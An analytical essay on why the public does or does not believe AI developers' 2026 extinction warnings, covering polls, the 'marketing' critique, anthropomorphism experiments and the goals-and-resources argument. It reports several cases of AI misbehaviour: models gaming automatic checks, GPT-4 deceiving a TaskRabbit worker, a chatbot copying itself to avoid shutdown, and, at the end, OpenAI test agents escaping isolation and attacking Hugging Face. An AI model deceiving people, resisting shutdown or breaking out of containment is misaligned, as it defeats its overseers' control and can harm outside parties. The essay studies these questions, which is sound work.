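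Some evidence also suggests that hearing about warnings isn't enough to persuade people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* describes a first round of research in which the testers argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned about them, but this failed to make a plausible case. The same people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A voter may want AI companies to report dangerous incidents because she wants that of any industry, so we can't infer how many people believed Hubinger from the large majorities who support safety rules.

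### Sincere but not trusted

Politico's pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean what they say. About half of respondents thought they did, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

If both polls describe the same population, at least 24% of Americans (50 + 74 − 100) think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone who believes that the leaders fear what they are building may distrust them for that very reason. Distrust of AI companies can therefore make an extinction warning more alarming, because the people giving the warning would also have to prevent the disaster.

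For other listeners, distrust makes the warning less believable. How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were serious than if it weren't. If a listener starts with a 1% estimate of the risk, and thinks developers would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time otherwise, her estimate should rise to about 7.5%. If she thinks they would give it 80% of the time either way, her estimate should stay at 1%. The marketing explanation, that AI companies publicise extreme dangers to make their products look powerful, is in effect an argument for the second calculation.

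### The marketing explanation

The better critics don't rely on the crude claim that the companies are lying, which is the easiest version of the criticism to reject. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that both adds to hype and depends on it. On this account, the warning helps to sell AI whatever the speaker intended, because a machine that could end humanity must be extremely powerful, and investors will pay a lot for such a machine.

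The comparison with Boeing fails because an aircraft's risk of crashing is simply a defect, while the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as outthinking people and acting without help, are the ones customers want. A warning about those abilities therefore also implies that the product is capable. The timing looked suspicious too, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios.

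The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, helped by centuries of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks Silicon Valley has spread a myth of very clever men who make things nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. On his account, the myth turns the danger of what they make into further proof of their genius. If people also accept that technical progress is inevitable, the only question left is whether the clever men can save us from what they are bound to build. Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. When Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball's earlier column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying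 distraction from its real problems* (2026), argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

Taken together, these arguments hold even if nobody planned anything. Investors give more money to founders who think AI will transform the world. Those founders hire people who agree, and people who find the idea silly take other jobs. After ten years of this, the leading companies would be full of employees who sincerely expect paradise or extinction, even if the truth were much duller. This is a reconstruction, but it is the strongest form of the marketing explanation because evidence that the employees are honest doesn't refute it.

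Lambert writes in Interconnects that "fear sells", meaning that fear is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. That explains why readers, journalists and X users passed the warning on, and it would be just as true if Anthropic had wished the post had never appeared. It doesn't support the claim about the companies made by the 26% who told Politico's pollsters that the warnings were marketing.

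### What Coxon and Anthropic had to lose

Coxon had an unusually good answer to the charge that he was promoting his employer, because Anthropic's staff receive their shares after six months and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could profit from general excitement about AI, though his post accused OpenAI of recklessness too. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* describes him as turning from an obscure researcher into a well-known critic literally overnight, but he could hardly have counted on becoming famous, given how little notice people had taken of Sharma.

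Coxon's lost shares are evidence only about him. Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic. Seymour calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned, even approved", but Marks said he was speaking for himself, and the company did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the resignation. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Anthropic had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That reply does turn a frightening story into a reason to buy from Anthropic, but most companies would try to do the same with any bad news, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted the news.

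The posts led to threats against Anthropic's business. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology and had earlier accused the company of fear-mongering, demanded that it halt its share sale pending an investigation of Coxon's claims. Senators discussed banning the kind of system Anthropic hopes to build. Marketers trying to impress investors would probably not choose a message that invites Congress to ban the product. Defenders of the marketing explanation can answer that few of these threats had been carried out. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Jacobin observes that years of such warnings haven't hurt business.

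The fear is also older than most of the products. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, remembers months spent with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who were convinced of the danger when AI was still mostly an abstract idea to the public. He did not believe them, but few of them can have been advertising a chatbot. Seymour has a reply to this as well, since such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. But starting a company because of a fear is different from inventing the fear to attract customers.

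Other critics cared less about Coxon's motives than about his evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anybody could correct. The complaint is fair, given that he accuses companies of gambling with lives. He may have had no examples to give, since he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. His claim that AI developers believe they might kill everyone has better support, because several of them promptly confirmed it. Their confirmation is evidence of what they believe, but readers need other evidence to judge whether they are right.

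### Which explanations can we test?

Finding out why developers give these warnings would help listeners judge how much weight the warnings deserve. It would not settle whether AI will kill anyone, because neither honesty nor a sales motive determines whether a warning is correct.

If the companies exaggerate on purpose, their staff should give lower odds in private than in public. Coxon claims that executives sound more worried in private, and Marks claims that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. Both are insiders, so a sceptic won't take their word for it. Internal messages released in a court case would be better evidence, as would an anonymous survey by an outside organisation. The timing of a warning just before a deal is weak evidence of exaggeration, because AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before one. A fair test would compare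 how often warnings appear in the weeks before deals and in other weeks.

Researchers could test whether the warnings work as marketing. They could show some investors or business customers an ordinary description of a model, show others the same description with an extinction warning from its developer, and ask both groups what they would pay. If the group that saw the warning offered less, companies might still be using such warnings as marketing, but the marketing would be ineffective.

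We can also test whether the companies are sincere about rivals. A company that builds AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a law that binds everyone, even an expensive one. Lobbying records on the FRONTIER Act and Sanders's proposals will show whether the companies that called for a slowdown in September supported rules that would cause one. If a company publicly supported a slowdown but quietly opposed a bill that would cause it, that would be hard to explain as fear of extinction, unless the company had a specific objection to the bill.

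Ball's version is harder to check. If it is right, people give higher odds after they join an AI company because their new colleagues talk that way. But new employees also see unreleased systems, which might give them good reasons to worry. To separate these explanations, a company would have to give outside researchers the same access and compare their estimates with those of its own staff. People who don't work for AI companies hold the belief too. Hinton has left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another prize-winning AI pioneer, issued a similar warning in May.

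As for Lambert's claim, fear alone can't predict which warnings spread, because Sharma's would then have spread further. An experiment could vary the wording and the speaker separately. Participants would read either that AI "could kill all humans" or that it poses "serious risks to society", with the warning attributed to an Anthropic employee, a university professor or a former employee who gave up his shares. If the frightening wording makes people share the warning but the speaker makes them believe it, the number of views is a poor guide to how many people believe it.

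## Does seeing AI as a person make an extinction warning more believable?

The September polls measured how many Americans were afraid of AI, but not what they pictured when they said so. Suppose Maria, a dental receptionist who uses a chatbot for letters and recipes, hears a man who helps build AI say on the radio that the chance of it killing everyone is above 10%. Before she believes him, she might want to know who would do the killing, whether it could, why it would, and whether he means what he says. Nobody seems to have studied how listeners work through these four questions, so this account is inference, though experiments are relevant to parts of it.

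### Who would do it, and why?

Maria would find the warning hard to make sense of if she thought of AI as software, because people don't worry that programs like spreadsheets will kill everyone. She would want to know which program the man meant and how it could hurt anybody. Thinking of AI as a person makes the warning easy to follow, because she can imagine the chatbot she talked to that morning as the killer.

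A user who sees a chatbot as a person can easily believe that it could cause human extinction. The chatbot drafts legal letters and explains chemistry, and a person who knew that much would be dangerous if he turned to crime. People also have hands, friends and bank accounts, and the user may not think to ask whether a chatbot has any of these.

The AI's motive is probably the hardest part for an engineer to explain, because he has to describe how training could give a system goals that nobody intended. Maria doesn't need that explanation if she thinks of the AI as a person, since a person might resent answering strangers' questions all day without pay and wouldn't want to be switched off.

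She has now answered three of her questions in half a minute without learning anything about how AI works. This probably makes the warning easier to believe. But she believes a mistreated servant will rebel, which may not be what the man on the radio meant.

People who don't see AI as a person seem to doubt that it would have a motive to harm anyone. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, often heard from sceptical friends and relatives that AI is just a machine without desires, so it would have no reason to become malicious. He made some progress by explaining how a program can pursue a goal without wanting anything. These are one campaigner's recollections, but they fit the idea that listeners who see AI as a person assume it can have motives, so they don't ask for one.

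Whether Maria thinks the man on the radio is sincere depends mostly on her opinion of AI companies. An opinion piece in Undark likens companies that warn about AI to Dr. Frankenstein "holding the pitchfork", and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with present harms. But whether she sees AI as a product or a person could also matter. If a manufacturer said his dishwashers might kill everyone and kept selling them, he would seem to be joking or advertising. It is much easier to believe a father who is frightened of his grown-up son and still lets him live at home.

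### Why the same person might seem harmless

Seeing the chatbot as a person may not make an extinction warning more believable to Maria, because she still has to decide what kind of person it is. Most of the people she knows have never tried to kill anyone, and her chatbot has been patient and polite for two years.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues in its essay *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people expect a very intelligent AI to be wise and kind as well. The essay gives no data for this. PauseAI also assumes that the warnings are right and tries to explain why people don't accept them, without considering that some people may have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

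Research on chatbots gives this point some support. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. The warmer and more understanding a model seemed, the more human-like people found it and the more they trusted it. People also trusted a model more when it seemed competent, but perceived competence did not predict how human-like they found it. So people who see a chatbot as a person are more likely to see a kind person than a brilliant one, and a kind person seems unlikely to commit mass murder.

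Seeming human can also make a system's advice feel safer. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use a financial advice program in versions designed to be more or less human-like. People who found the program more human-like trusted it more, and that trust led them to see less risk. Among participants who knew a lot about finance, however, those who found the program more human-like saw more risk. The researchers controlled the design but not how human it seemed to each person, so people who trust easily may have rated the program as both more human-like and more trustworthy. The study also looked at the risk of losing money, which is very different from the risk of extinction.

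An AI would need to be able to plan in order to kill people, but that ability can also make it seem more trustworthy, because people can't trust a machine to make good decisions unless they think it can make decisions at all. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* describes experiments in which people played games for money with bots whose written descriptions gave them different amounts of agency or experience. Perceived agency affected how far people trusted a bot with their money, and perceived experience affected how generous they were to it.

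Heavy users also seem less worried than light ones. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it. They were also more likely to expect AI with subjective experience to behave morally. Pleasant conversations may have reassured them, or people who were already less worried about AI may have been more willing to use it.

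Maria has another reason to doubt the warning. This morning the chatbot left the yeast out of her bread recipe, and a person who made that mistake would seem unlikely to be capable of causing human extinction. This inference is unsafe for AI, which can fail at easy tasks and still do hard ones well, but it comes from the same view of AI as a person that made the killing seem possible. Whether she believes the warning may depend on whether she used the chatbot for a legal letter or for baking just before she turned on the radio.

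### Does a mind of its own make AI seem dangerous?

People who picture AI as a person often imagine it with both a will of its own and feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They defined autonomy as an AI governing itself and sentience as sensing and feeling.

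Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on at any time and had recently dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until somebody needed it. The sentient Corion enjoyed a cool breeze and stayed content for a long time, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally, they rated whether AI in general may harm people, including future generations, and whether they supported bans on various kinds of advanced AI.

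| Experiment | People | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | More perceived harm, more support for bans |
| 3 | 741 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | No clear change in perceived harm, less support for bans |
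| 4 | 1,451 | More perceived harm, no clear change in support for bans | No clear change in either |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, which is the best experimental evidence here that people fear a machine more when they see a will in it. But the effect was small. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, while perceived harm rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in harm ratings.

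The experiments may understate the effect. Participants read about one imaginary assistant, Corion, and then judged AI in general, so they could find Corion wilful without changing their minds about other systems. Corion also used its freedom only to read about the weather. An AI that used its freedom to copy itself to another computer might have frightened people more.

Autonomy may have failed to increase support for bans because it added so little fear. People who saw more harm in AI were considerably more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. If it affected support for bans only through that fear, and the experiment's correlation of 0.51 was causal, support would have risen by about 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with 254 people can't reliably detect an effect that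 small.

The results for sentience differed from one experiment to the next. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment may have assumed that an AI with feelings would also have a will of its own. They also note that ChatGPT came out before the third experiment and may have changed what people thought about AI.

Describing Corion as sentient affected sympathy more consistently. It generally made people more inclined to think that AI deserves fair or respectful treatment, though describing Corion as autonomous did this too. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a series of US surveys, found that both its researchers and a group of forecasters had underestimated the public's moral concern for sentient AI, but not how threatening the public found it. So people who see feelings in AI may both fear it and want to protect it, as Blake Lemoine wanted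 to protect LaMDA.

### Does human-like writing make people more afraid?

Critics of how companies and journalists write about AI often assume that seeing AI as a person makes an extinction warning more believable. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that anthropomorphic language fuels the misconception that AI systems are beyond human control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

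Participants read seven or eight pages adapted from real articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as jobs, safety testing and loss of control, including whether humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

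The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect or no effect, and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With the two technologies combined, they found evidence of no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, including loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects of wording in general, but weaker evidence on loss of control for language models, the measure closest to an extinction warning about chatbots.

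It also tested how people write about AI more than how readers picture it. Whether an article uses the word "think" is unlikely to change whether someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for two years sees it as a person. Chen and colleagues' companion video did change how much of a mind participants saw in language models, but that research was about mental capacities and trust, not extinction. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes how much people see AI as a person and then measures how likely they think extinction is.

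Online discussions don't show a simple link either. *Anthropomorphism, Sentiment, and AI Hype on Reddit* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, analysed forums about language models and compared people who used the models for coding, writing and media. It measured hype by looking for text that combined language about the future, certainty, and risk or reward, so confident predictions of doom or paradise could both count. How anthropomorphism related to negative feelings and to hype varied with what people used the chatbot for. This counts against the idea that humanising AI always makes people more fearful. But people who post in such forums are unusually interested in AI, and an analysis of their posts can't show whether the fear or the humanising language came first.

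### Who gets the blame?

Human-like language could affect whom Maria blames, even if it doesn't make her more afraid. "AI could kill everyone" presents AI as the culprit, and rewording it as "companies could build something that kills everyone" shifts responsibility to the companies.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. made an error and recommended the cure. The other version described Dr. A.I. more like an instrument, and nobody in it made an error. Students then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, its company and the patients were.

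Petersen and Almor report that the first version shifted blame from the company to the AI, and that only students with less experience of AI blamed the AI more. These results come from a statistical model that took experience into account, but the plain averages don't show the shift. Average blame for the AI was about 50 with the first version and 49 with the second. Blame for the company was slightly higher with the first version (72 against 69), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Experience made a clearer difference. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

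In an experiment reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, researchers led some people to see more mind in an AI, and those people blamed it somewhat more when something went wrong. Petersen (2025) found in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* that describing AI as acting by itself can make readers hold it more responsible for good results too.

These effects are modest, and the students blamed the company more than the AI in both versions. If Maria is like them, she can picture AI as the killer and still be angriest with the man on the radio. That may be part of why so many Americans found AI leaders sincere but did not trust them.

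### What do warnings change?

Several experiments have tested warnings themselves. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

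The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In Maria's terms, the headlines mainly affected whether people thought AI could cause a catastrophe. They may also have affected whether people thought it would, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem.

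Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent evidence that they do. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the next experiment didn't replicate this. Whatever they had read, participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Participants read only a few headlines once, so the experiments can't show how a month of news about extinction would affect people.

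Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a set of articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they also became more convinced that humans will lose control of AI.

After reading about catastrophe, people also described a chatbot in more human-like terms. The evidence is weak, because the reported Bayes factor of 2.7 means the results were only 2.7 times as likely if the change was real as if it wasn't. If the change is real, a warning can make people see AI as more of a person. A survey that found more fear among people who humanise AI would then be hard to interpret, because the fear could have come first.

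Wilson compared four kinds of message in a pilot study of 100 Americans. Participants read a message about worried experts, an explanation of how AI could pursue its goals too literally, an analogy with a young businessperson, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the study had no control group, participants judged their own change of mind immediately after reading, and a fifth of them were Wilson's friends and relatives.

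The story raised concern the most and the explanation of how machines pursue goals raised it the least, although Wilson had found such explanations effective in conversation. Only about 25 people read each of the four texts, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). If a larger study found the same differences, that would suggest people find a sequence of events more convincing than an explanation of goals. It would not show that people need a human-like villain to be convinced, because a story about losing control does not have to contain one.

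### "It's just science fiction"

Wilson found it hard to persuade friends and relatives that catastrophic risks were real concerns and not "far-fetched science fiction". Maria may also dismiss the warning as science fiction, and seeing AI as a person makes this more likely. The resentful servant who doesn't want to be switched off gave her a culprit and a motive, which make the warning easier to imagine. But he is also roughly the character she knows from films, so picturing him makes the warning sound more like fiction.

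"It's just science fiction" can mean that people believe the warning only because they have seen it in a film. This objection has some merit. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant stories about AI come from the imagination of science fiction writers rather than the state of the technology. One of them agreed that superintelligence is easy to discuss because people can describe it vividly, but doubted that this makes it the greatest risk.

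So Maria should not count vividness as evidence for the warning, or its resemblance to a film as evidence against it. Anyone who dismissed the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 because it sounded like the 2011 film *Contagion* was making a mistake.

The comparison is more useful when it comes with a reason. The Undark piece mentions Skynet, but it also argues that models that predict the next word have no obvious path to becoming an AI that could form hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it. People who work on AI can answer that argument because it is about the technology. The argument also shows that critics may picture the danger as a hostile person too, and may doubt the warning partly because they see no such person in today's models.

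A label such as "sci-fi doom" sometimes takes the place of an argument about extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and cited critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". When Hoes announced her results, she wrote that people consistently prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepts the finding. Anyone who reads only the announcement sees extinction described as science fiction alongside the results, although the experiments did not test whether it is.

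Films can also reassure people who take them seriously. PauseAI points out that the hero usually wins because the supposedly superior machine makes a foolish mistake. Maria might accept that AI could turn against us and still expect somebody to switch it off in time.

A speaker could try to avoid the comparison by leaving out the villain. He might describe companies and governments that hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. This sounds much less like *The Terminator*, but Maria would then have to work out again who does the killing and why, without a familiar character to help her.

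### Do people fear AI, or people who use it?

Polls suggest that Americans fear people using AI to do harm more than they fear a machine with a will of its own. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. The CBS News survey that month, which covered the two dangers in separate questions, found the same order.

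In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 67% did not choose autonomous agents as the greater concern. At least 40% (73 + 67 − 100) must be in both groups. Some of them may have been thinking of a government with AI weapons, or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a disease. So a headline about fear for human survival is poor evidence that most people expect a machine to rebel.

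The 33% aren't all afraid of a wilful machine either. An autonomous agent can do harm because somebody gave it a badly worded task, and a person can fear that as she would fear a lorry with no brakes. But people had to choose one answer, so the 33% doesn't measure how many fear AI acting by itself. Someone who is very worried about terrorists and almost as worried about AI would still count towards the 52%. In the CBS survey, where people didn't have to choose, most were also worried about AI models acting on their own.

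People who fear misuse must still believe that AI is very capable, because a terrorist gains little from an assistant that can't help him. They don't have to believe that AI wants anything, since the terrorist already has a motive. So people can be frightened of a chatbot because they expect it to be able to do almost anything, without seeing it as a person.

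## Does the case for extinction risk depend on AI being like a person?

Researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone by itself, rather than as a terrorist's weapon, have to explain what would lead it to do so. In films, the cause is hatred or a wish to stay alive. The researchers' argument is instead about goals and what helps to achieve them, but critics suspect that it still assumes an AI like the characters in films.

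### The argument from goals and resources

The argument is older than chatbots. In Amanda Gefter's critical essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that much of the case for extinction risk has rested on this argument for perhaps thirty years. In a post on AI agents, the investor Tunguz cites two early versions: Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012).

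The argument begins with the claim that AI systems will pursue goals competently. Here, a goal is a result that a system keeps working towards, trying another way when one fails. A satnav does this when it finds a way around a closed road, and nobody thinks it wants to arrive. AI agents can do this over thousands of steps, and companies are trying to make them better at it because customers want tasks finished.

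Training may also give a system goals that nobody intended. Developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They can only reward some of its behaviour. If they want a model that writes working software and they reward programs that pass an automatic check, training will strengthen anything that passes, including tricks that fool the check. A model that has learned to pass checks may look identical to one that has learned to write good software until there is a chance to cheat.

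The last claim is that money, computers, access and continued operation help with almost any goal. In the usual example, a system told to make paper clips gathers resources and prevents people from switching it off, because both lead to more paper clips. Geoffrey Hinton told Gefter that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people give it.

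An AI could have a reason to avoid being switched off without fearing death. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it can finish. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the job is curing a disease or counting paper clips.

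The result depends on how likely people are to catch the agent and stop it. If trying to prevent the shutdown carried a 30% risk of this, the agent's chance of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. So the argument is most worrying for systems that people can't reliably catch.

The case for extinction also requires that the system be capable enough to overcome people's resistance, and that its goal give it no reason to keep people alive. People might then die because they were in the way, or because the system had used up something they needed. Vermeer's complaint that extinction forecasts rest on untestable assumptions applies most strongly to these two premises.

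None of the premises mentions consciousness, hatred or a human character. People often describe them in words that do, but the same claims can be made without any mental words:

| Everyday version | Version without mental words |
|---|---|
| It is clever and determined | When one route to a result fails, the system finds another |
| It wants something we didn't ask for | Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, including things nobody meant to reward |
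| It wants power | Money, computers and access make most results easier to reach |
| It wants to live | A system that is off can do nothing more towards a result |

### Does "goal" bring a person back in?

Gefter writes, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire," and doubts that a language model can desire anything. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that words such as "thinking", "understanding" and "wanting" can introduce unstated assumptions about sentience. In September 2026, Mitchell made a similar complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, about the "misleading anthropomorphic metaphors" that AI researchers have used since the field began.

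Rewording the premises answers part of this complaint, since someone can accept every premise in the right-hand column and still deny that any machine has ever wanted anything. But the critics can reply that people find the reworded premises plausible only because they are still imagining an unusually obsessive person.

Mitchell points out that someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop her. Mitchell thinks that expecting an intelligent system to do so reflects a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

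The coffee example shows that intelligence needn't lead to seeking power. But fetching coffee takes five minutes and hardly anyone would try to stop it, so there is almost nothing to gain from taking over the world first. The person also cares about things besides coffee, such as keeping her friends and staying out of prison. Researchers who worry about AI fear that training might not give an AI any such concerns. They can accept the example and still worry about a system with a long, difficult task. Mitchell is also judging what AI would do by what humans do, which is close to the habit she warns against.

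Mitchell likes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the single-minded AI in these arguments is modelled on big corporations, which pursue shareholder value regardless of what they destroy. That may well be where the idea came from. But a corporation has no feelings of its own, so the comparison also suggests that something can do great harm in pursuit of a goal without a humanlike mind. The example is imperfect, because corporations consist of people, who do have wishes.

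Mitchell also compares chatbots with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody worries that Sora will try to stay switched on to finish a video. She thinks people imagine an instinct for self-preservation in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Her argument is a good reason not to worry just because a chatbot writes that it is afraid of dying. It is less reassuring about agents, which differ from Sora in what they do as well as in how they use language. Sora turns a request into a video and stops, while an agent can run a command, check the result and try something else.

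A better objection is that an AI's goals may not last. People's goals usually last from one day to the next, so when we hear that a system has a goal, we assume it will keep it. But a language model can play a ruthless planner in one conversation and a nursery teacher in the next, depending on the text it receives. A goal that disappears at the end of a conversation is much less dangerous than one that appears in every copy of the model. The case for extinction risk therefore depends on training producing tendencies that persist across many situations. Researchers can find out whether training does this only by studying particular systems.

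### Observing goals without assuming a mind

The argument from goals and resources depends only on how an AI behaves, not on whether it has intent. Some people go further than Mitchell and say there is nothing to worry about because agents have no agency. Platformer quotes one of them, who thinks it is a category error to see intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior", but that description implies that the behaviour occurs.

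Researchers can look for such behaviour without knowing what produces it. They can block a system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another, or change what earns a reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Dennett's intentional stance likewise works whether or not a system has a mind.

Behaviour alone may not show what a system is aiming for, though. A system that keeps giving right answers may be aiming for the truth, the reward or whatever its user seems to expect, and these goals would lead it to act differently in a new situation. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and even when it sounds candid, it may leave out or misdescribe what caused the action.

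### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told a story on two television programmes and in the *New York Times* about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In his version, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. It couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people.

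Gefter compared his story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account. They said it already had a TaskRabbit account, gave it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it strayed from the task, they told it that the worker knew how to solve captchas.

The most alarming part of Harari's story, that GPT-4 came up with the idea of hiring a human, is false. The researchers supplied the plan, the money and the false identity, and GPT-4 could hardly admit to being a robot while playing Mary Brown. The transcripts do support the smaller claim that GPT-4 made up an excuse that helped with its task. Gefter finds this unsurprising, because the internet is full of accounts of how hard captchas are for people with poor eyesight. That explains where the excuse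 came from, but the worker would have been just as deceived whether GPT-4 was scheming or only producing statistically likely text.

Gefter says Harari's version is nearly identical to an earlier one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's training and failures. The version in the system card left out the prompts and the researchers' help. She suspects that companies publish such stories because they are good advertising, which is a form of the marketing explanation.

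She also criticises Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. Gefter contrasts this with transcripts from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", then gave it an email saying that the company was shutting it down and explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a system card from Anthropic, so he and Gefter may have been describing different tests.

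The instructions Gefter quotes told the chatbot to care about renewable energy. They don't mention staying switched on, although she writes that it didn't care about being shut down until a human told it to. Copying itself was a way to carry on with the job, as the argument from goals and resources predicts. The test is still weak evidence of what AI would do in ordinary use, because the researchers made the chatbot single-minded and gave it the escape route. A more natural test would leave the system to find its own way round an obstacle.

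### "Went rogue" or "did what the test rewarded"?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways round obstacles that the company had expected to stop them. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit flaws in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

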